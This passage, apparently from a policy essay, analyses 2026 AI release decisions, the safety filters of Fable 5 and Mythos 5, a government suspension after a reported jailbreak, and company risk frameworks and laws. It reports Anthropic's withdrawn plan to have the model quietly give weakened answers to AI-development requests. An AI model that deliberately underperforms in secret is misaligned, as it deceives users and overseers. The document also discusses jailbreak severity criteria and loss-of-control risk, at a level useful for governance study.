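Some people who admired Fable 5 also complained about it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called its filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

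The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many critics were making the wrong comparison. Ordinary users were never going to get Mythos 5, and without Fable 5 they would have received an Opus answer every time instead of about 5% of the time. Anyone who disliked Fable 5 could also keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before.

This is a good defence of releasing Fable 5 rather than releasing nothing, but Fable 5 wasn't a better choice than Opus 4.8 for every customer. It cost more, and Anthropic required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. A law firm or hospital might reasonably have preferred the weaker model with stricter privacy.

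The defence is weaker when the alternative is a better filter. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a narrower biology filter that it believed still caught the dangerous requests. If so, the June version of Fable 5 was on the frontier between capability and safety only because the narrower filter wasn't finished. Whether Anthropic should have waited depends on how much two months of access was worth to everyone else.

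The filters also made it harder to say how capable the public model was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, and argues that evaluators should measure how much capability users receive. That means testing with the filters on, since the public can't use the model without them, but the resulting scores can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts a threshold.

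### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. The model would still answer these requests, but with its effectiveness deliberately reduced. The system card described this plan in a passage that Anthropic has since replaced, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it at the time. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

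Anthropic's stated reason for a filter was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a filter would also limit people willing to ignore the terms. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how serious the risk was.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the reaction was harsh. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who develop AI.

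Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, raised the most serious problem with Anthropic's reasoning, which is that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. The frontier would then keep advancing while the gap between Anthropic and everyone else widened. The policy makes more sense if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but Anthropic made that judgement itself.

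Neyshabur's objection depends on how precisely the filter worked. Anthropic said the filter targeted work such as building the infrastructure for training large models and should not affect most AI research. But with a hidden filter, a researcher would have had no easy way to check this, and could have mistaken a weakened answer for evidence that an idea didn't work.

Anthropic conceded within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. By June 11 the company had changed the system card, and Fable 5 passed these requests to an Opus model and notified the user. Anthropic warned that the filters might wrongly catch more requests while the company refined the filters.

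The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the greater openness but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert's Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent. The secrecy therefore mattered more to Lambert than the lost capability.

The original policy probably looked good on the usual measures, since it affected very few requests and was hard for a violator to detect. But it sacrificed honesty with users, which neither capability scores nor counts of harmful answers measure. Outsiders could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

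### The US government suspends access

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans who were using Mythos 5 to protect important software.

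The government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in US use of such controls on AI models.

According to Anthropic, the government cited national security in the letter but gave no specific details of its concern. According to later accounts, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, described reports that this had alarmed the White House about China's access to the model.

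Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It said that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models for minor ones would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

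Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. This is fairly strong evidence that the reported bypass added little danger by itself. A government could still worry that if researchers had found a minor bypass so soon, attackers might find a serious one. Tests of the known bypass can't settle that worry, because it concerns unknown weaknesses. If this was the government's reasoning, the government didn't explain it in the letter.

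The order's use of nationality rules is harder to defend. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a foreign employee at Anthropic was presumably not the main concern. Restricting who may receive a technology does not address the problem that prompted the order, which was what a filter let through.

Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models during the suspension. They lost the extra capability Fable 5 had over the next best model, along with any work that depended on Fable 5. To judge whether the order was worthwhile, the government would have needed to compare that loss with the additional harm attackers could do with Fable 5 beyond what they could already do with other models.

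### What changed before the models returned

On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

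If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, the new filter made Fable 5 less useful without preventing much harm. Few exchange rates would justify that trade. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, and the filter wasn't all that the government gained. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, with time to test both before a broad release
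- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

These commitments could matter more than the filter, since they apply to later models that may be more dangerous. They also help officials see the available options more clearly before a release, when changing course is easier. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests that officials believed they had a say over releases. Anthropic wanted regulation to set rules for this that applied equally to every frontier developer.

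Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones need an urgent response. Their draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
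|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak helps users do far more than existing tools would |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | People can easily find the technique |

This is a multi-criteria decision analysis problem, and the hard part is combining the scores. Suppose one jailbreak greatly helps a few specialists, while another gives modest help but anyone can find it online. Neither is worse on all four criteria, so the companies will need weights or some other rule to decide which is more serious. Whoever sets that rule would influence when a government steps in.

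### The cost of Fable 5.1's filters

Anthropic released its next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1. They are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much filters reduce performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and engineering.

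| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (fewer filters) | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 (public) | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Mythos 5 (fewer filters) | 45% |
| Fable 5 (public) | 42% |

Mythos 5.1 beat Fable 5.1 by 5.1 percentage points and Opus 5 by 8.6 points, so on this test the filters removed about three fifths of the new model's advantage over the less restricted Opus 5.

Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. The standard errors are about what random variation between attempts would produce, so they probably leave out the uncertainty from having only 66 tasks. The 3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could easily be noise.

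The size of the gap also depends on what happens after a filter fires. In most of Anthropic's tests, an Opus model took over and sometimes finished the task. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero whenever a filter fired. A customer whose software can't switch to another model may therefore see a larger gap than the one measured on Terminal-Bench.

To infer Anthropic's exchange rate from the gap, one would also need to know how much harm the filters prevented. If they prevented h harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests, then by giving the public Fable 5.1 rather than Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acted as if

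w ≥ 5.1 ÷ h

With 10 harmful answers prevented, w would be at least 0.51, and with only 1 prevented, at least 5.1. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic reported that when nobody tried to evade the filters, they stopped the model from making any progress on offensive hacking tests. This is useful evidence that the filters work, but it doesn't give h, because real attackers do try to evade them.

Anthropic said it had given Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. As a model becomes more capable, each mistake by its filters may do more damage, so a developer can reasonably choose a stricter setting even if its values haven't changed. However, the new filters wrongly flagged fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to flag a request than Opus 5's.

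Customers also won a concession on privacy. In June Anthropic had described 30-day data retention as part of its defence against new attacks. In September it announced a system that would detect misuse while keeping the data under the customer's control, with a first release planned for later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which meant Anthropic was willing to give up one of its safeguards for some customers, at least temporarily.

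### Two operating points at once

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement in November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two recently expanded programmes. Tiered access removes the need for a single balance that suits both the public and people with a good reason to use dangerous capabilities.

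In the five-version example, suppose the developer thinks that harmful answers to honest users do little damage and applies an exchange rate of 0.3 to them. The public also includes a few misusers, who raise the average rate to 2. B is then the best single version for the public, scoring 58 to D's 37. For a group of only honest users, D scores 71 and B scores 63.1. If the developer gives B to the public and D to the honest group, the honest group gains 7.9 points and the public loses nothing.

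No vetting is perfect, and the more capable version is right for the vetted group only if few misusers get in. The group's average rate is

0.3 + share of misusers × (rate for misusers − 0.3)

D stops being the best version when this average exceeds 0.5. Misusers add 1.7 to the average in the public, but can add at most 0.2 in the vetted group if D is to remain the best version, so vetting has to make them at least 8.5 times rarer. That may be harder than it looks, because a serious attacker has more reason to apply than most people do.

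Tiered release also leaves some risks unchanged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied them would get the model without its external filters. Anthropic said in June that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities this way. It didn't think such states were making this a priority.

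Someone must also decide who gets the better version. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. A hospital in another country may face the same hackers as an American one, with weaker tools to defend itself. Vetting by country can exclude honest users as well as attackers.

OpenAI also used tiers, with a small group of early testers and stricter limits for riskier accounts. It rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk but still released them to the public, with restrictions on use. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower cyber risk category of its own framework, but the two companies use different scales, so their ratings don't show which model was more dangerous.

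The two approaches differ in how easily outsiders can see the choice. Anthropic gives its main versions separate names, so a reader can compare Fable's score with Mythos's. A boundary that varies between accounts can match restrictions more closely to each user's risk, but two people using the same named model may face different restrictions, so an outsider's test of one account may not apply to another.

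### What developers left out of the record

| Decision | Who chose | Options made public | Main evidence | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Release the update or withhold it | User tests, against testers' doubts | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Only the restricted release it chose | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic released a public version in June |
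| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Broad filters now or better filters later | Tests of dangerous abilities and of the filters | Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Only the policy it chose | Concern about faster AI development | Anthropic made the limits visible within days |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Only the order it gave | A report of a bypass | The government lifted it on June 30 |
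| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | Two versions, with scores for both | Tests of capability, misuse and filters | Anthropic released version 5.2 in November |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Only the access tiers it chose | A "Critical" cyber rating and tests of refusals | – |

Even the fullest of these records lists only two options, while a developer adjusting a filter could have considered dozens. Without knowing which options were rejected, an outsider can infer little about the chooser's exchange rate. Suppose a developer releases version C from the five-version example. If it had built all five, the choice implies a rate between 0.5 and 1.4. If it had built only A and C, the choice implies only that the rate was below 3. If it had also rejected a version with 75 points and 3 harmful answers, choosing C was a mistake whatever its exchange rate.

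The cases also can't show how often developers choose well, because they are an unrepresentative sample. People investigated the GPT-4o update because it went badly, and they argued about Fable 5 because its filters annoyed them. A developer that quietly withheld a dangerous model, or released a slightly too risky one without incident, would have left little public record.

Good outcomes also don't prove that a choice was right. If nobody used Fable 5 to cause a catastrophe, the filters may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the harm was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days of the full release. Developers can learn about that kind of harm from experience and correct it quickly, but they can't safely learn about catastrophes that way.

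Publishing every rejected setting could help attackers, since it might show them where a filter is weak. Before the release, a developer could instead give auditors a list of the versions it tested, their scores and the reasons for its choice. OpenAI explained its decision about GPT-4o a week after the update went out. Two months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic described the delay it had rejected for the model. Both explanations came too late for outsiders to influence the choices.

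## What company frameworks, codes and laws say about who decides

Leading AI companies have written policies that leave release decisions to their own executives. Laws in California and the European Union mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and then follow what they wrote. Proposals in the US Congress would let the government block a release. None of these documents specifies how much safety to trade for capability, and few define how much risk is acceptable.

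### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The two executives decide whether the report is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis.

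Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. But Anthropic does not quantify the benefits or the risks, and it sets no limit on how much risk the benefits can justify.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

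At OpenAI, the leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the leaders can act without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, which comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

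OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The test mentions only harm, but "sufficiently" gives OpenAI's leaders room to weigh benefits without saying so. They can also release a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, as they did with Astra.

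Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. The company refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", which the company doesn't define.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
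|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |
| What triggers stronger safeguards | Capability thresholds | "High" or "Critical" capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main test | Whether benefits justify the risks | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
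| Role of rivals' conduct | Can justify going ahead, if the board and the Trust approve | Can justify weaker safeguards | The company has argued that one developer's security measures achieve much less if others don't match them |

### What a capability threshold leaves out

All three companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company must add safeguards. Risk tolerance is how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a developer should set its risk tolerance first and derive the thresholds from it.

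A simplified model of misuse shows how the two are related:

expected attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help leads to an attack

Suppose 200 people a year seek help with a biological attack, and a model's full help would give each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year. If the tolerable number is 0.01 a year, the safeguards can let through at most 5% of these people. If the next model raises the chance of success to 1 in 200, the safeguards can let through at most 1%.

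Any two of a developer's risk tolerance, its model's capability and the strength of its safeguards determine the third. A developer that publishes only a threshold and a list of safeguards has therefore accepted some unstated level of risk. If the safeguards around the first model let through 10% of these people, the developer has accepted 0.02 attacks a year. Outsiders can't do this calculation because they rarely know how many people try or how many get through. Campos and colleagues complain that most third parties cannot infer a developer's tolerance from its choice of safeguards.

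Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold for automated AI research brings more scrutiny, such as a compulsory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on the models concerned, but it doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company treats the threshold as met if it sees AI double the pace of progress in AI capabilities or expects it to do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

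Anthropic can also pause releases whenever it chooses. On November 30, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### How one study scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues of the risk-management organisation SaferAI published scores for the frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. One or two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others checked the results. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

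Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The companies did especially badly on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the 12 combined the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. xAI, for example, named a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but didn't say what chance of such an event it would accept.

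Nearly every company scored zero on seeking guidance from the public or regulators about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. The companies did much better on describing how they decide whether to proceed or stop, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Most had written a procedure for deciding but had not defined how much risk it should allow.

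These scores measure what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by making promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its framework committed it to sharing results. Companies also get credit for having a process, even a poor one.

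The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues based these on the framework by Campos and colleagues, which also came from SaferAI, and three people worked on both papers. A low score therefore partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's recommendations. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

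The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The changes could raise or lower the policy's score, because Anthropic now plans public outside reviews of its Risk Reports but has dropped its commitment to pause. The new version still doesn't state what probability of catastrophe Anthropic would accept, so its score for risk tolerance would probably stay low.

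### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that would exist without it, so a company's estimate depends on which other models it assumes will be available. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% a year if no advanced model is available. Two companies have similar models, and releasing either one alone would raise the chance to 5%. Releasing both would raise it to 5.5%, because most attackers need only one. Each company would then estimate its model's marginal risk at 4 percentage points if it assumes the other model won't be available, but only 0.5 points if it assumes the other will be.

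If each company assumes that the other will release its model, each can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point, even though together they add 4.5 points. If a company instead compared against a world with neither model, it would say that it adds 4 points by itself. Measurement can't settle which baseline is right, because that depends on whether the rival's release is beyond anyone's control.

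Anthropic's policy uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To judge whether a team would otherwise need such an expert, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's new model can't make Anthropic's own model look harmless. But when Anthropic considers marginal risk, it compares its models' risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which grow as rivals release more models.

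The policy limits how Anthropic can use this argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and acknowledge significant risks even where its own contribution is small. These rules make the argument harder to use without scrutiny, but they don't stop several companies from each adding a little risk.

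Competitors' conduct can also make Anthropic's standard stricter. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. Both promises depend on Anthropic's assessment of what its competitors are doing, which it admits will often be uncertain.

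OpenAI has a similar clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition would prevent a simple race to the bottom between two companies. But OpenAI's safeguards could still be much weaker than it would have chosen alone, as long as the rival's were even weaker.

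A marginal comparison is a sensible way to judge one release if nothing can change what rivals do. But it works poorly for deciding how much risk the industry should tolerate, because the companies making the comparison also create the baseline.

### Limits in the British nuclear industry

British regulators publish the kind of numbers that AI companies leave out. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, the Health and Safety Executive set out its approach to the yearly chance that a nuclear plant will kill a particular member of the public.

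| Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained |
| Below 1 in a million | Maintain the standard, since the risk is broadly acceptable |

The operator has to show that its plant meets these standards, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

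The same approach would work on the five-version example. Suppose a regulator declares more than 30 harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests unacceptable and fewer than 2 broadly acceptable. This rules out Version E, which gives 50. For the other versions, suppose society's exchange rate is 1 capability point per harmful answer, and a loss of capability is grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the safety benefit.

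- Moving from D to C costs 6 points and avoids 12 harmful answers, so the developer must do it.
- Moving from C to B costs 7 points and avoids 5 harmful answers. The cost is less than 15, so the developer must do this too.
- Moving from B to A costs 14 points and avoids only 2 harmful answers. The cost is more than 6, so the developer can stop at B.

An even-handed comparison at the same exchange rate would have led to C. The British system therefore sets a limit and deliberately favours safety below it. Anthropic's comparison of risks and benefits resembles the middle band, but it has no published upper limit or stated bias towards safety.

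The nuclear numbers wouldn't transfer well to AI, because they describe the risk to one person living with a local hazard. A limit for AI would have to account for disasters that kill many people at once. If all 8 billion people on Earth faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from AI each year, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. The gap between the industries is still large. The Redwood researcher mentioned earlier expects AI companies to impose a yearly risk of 10% or more of losing control to AI. If losing control killed everyone, that would be at least a thousand times the British limit.

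### Whether regulators should set the tolerance

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance "through democratically legitimate processes", because it represents the risk society is willing to accept. They use aviation as their model, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, decided that catastrophic failures should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

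Another reason for a single authority is that somebody has to divide an overall limit on risk among developers. Society's tolerance covers the total risk from all AI systems, which no company controls. If five developers each accept an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, society faces a chance of about 4.9% a year.

Critics of this idea doubt that regulators could keep up. Toh and Jain (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026) describe legal thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. Their example is the EU's rule that a model may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This number is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. They consider companies' own frameworks fast but unverified, and prefer an independent body that would certify models against published tests.

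A harder objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough. An aircraft maker can test parts and study decades of accidents, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. If a regulator set a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, a developer could submit an optimistic estimate that officials had no way to refute. The precise number might give the public false confidence.

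The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a society's tolerance for catastrophe doesn't need to change whenever a company trains a new model. The tests and safeguards do need to change that often, but a regulator could leave those to evaluators who work faster. Leaving the decision with companies doesn't solve the measurement problem, since they have to judge the same uncertain risk. That problem is a reason to express limits partly in terms that inspectors can check, such as how often a standard set of attacks gets past a safeguard.

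Campos and colleagues say that, until regulators act, developers should publish their own risk tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Even a perfect risk tolerance would only rule out some versions of a model, without determining which of the others to release.

### The law in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, published in 2025, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the EU's AI Office, and promises to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. The developer therefore sets both the limit on risk and the balance it strikes within that limit. But the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or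 recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This gives the Commission something close to a veto, though developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

California's law, SB 53, gives the state less power. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the law applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The largest fine for a single violation is therefore at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that commits to little in its framework also has little risk of being fined for breaking it.

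Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report gives a rationale for this emphasis on disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. It notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and that companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Better information would help the state decide later whether it needs stricter rules. The report also recommends outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, since a company's own description of its safety work may be incomplete.

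New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law and also covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this vague limit and emphasized published frameworks and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.

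OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on input from external experts and on who is responsible for managing risk.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

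Neither deadline gives the government a say over which version of a model a company releases. The auditors may have little say either. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but can't conclude that a release exceeded the company's risk tolerance if those rules don't state one. Anthropic already commissions such a review about once a year, and its policy limits the review to procedures rather than results.

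Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status | What the government could do |
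|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | See the developer's criteria, and restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | See the paperwork, and fine broken promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | See the paperwork and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Rely on companies' promises about safety teams, auditors and internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Veto a model, without binding federal safety standards |
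| MONITOR Act | Bill | Veto a model by withholding approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Veto a model, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

A slow or understaffed regulator causes different problems depending on whether it has the power to block releases or developers must seek its approval. If the government has to act to stop a release, a dangerous model goes out when nobody reviews it in time. The MONITOR Act would instead require developers to wait for approval before releasing advanced models, so slow reviews would hold back useful ones.

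The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

Anthropic supports some of these ideas, although they would bind it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should block or reverse releases that fall short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development. Anthropic's policy also says that outside bodies would be best placed to decide which developers' safety arguments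 are adequate. The company has a commercial interest in rules that also restrain its rivals, but its support for them follows from its reason for weakening its own commitments, namely that it could not hold back alone.

Even when a regulator can veto a release, the developer still chooses which versions the regulator considers. Suppose the public currently uses version A, and the regulator's exchange rate is 1. The regulator would score A at 49, C at 63 and D at 57. If the developer submits only D, the regulator does better by approving it than by keeping A. The regulator would prefer C, but it can't insist on C without knowing that C exists. The developer can't get E approved this way, because E scores only 30, which is below A.

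### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a developer are the most likely to learn about model versions it rejected. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

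OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
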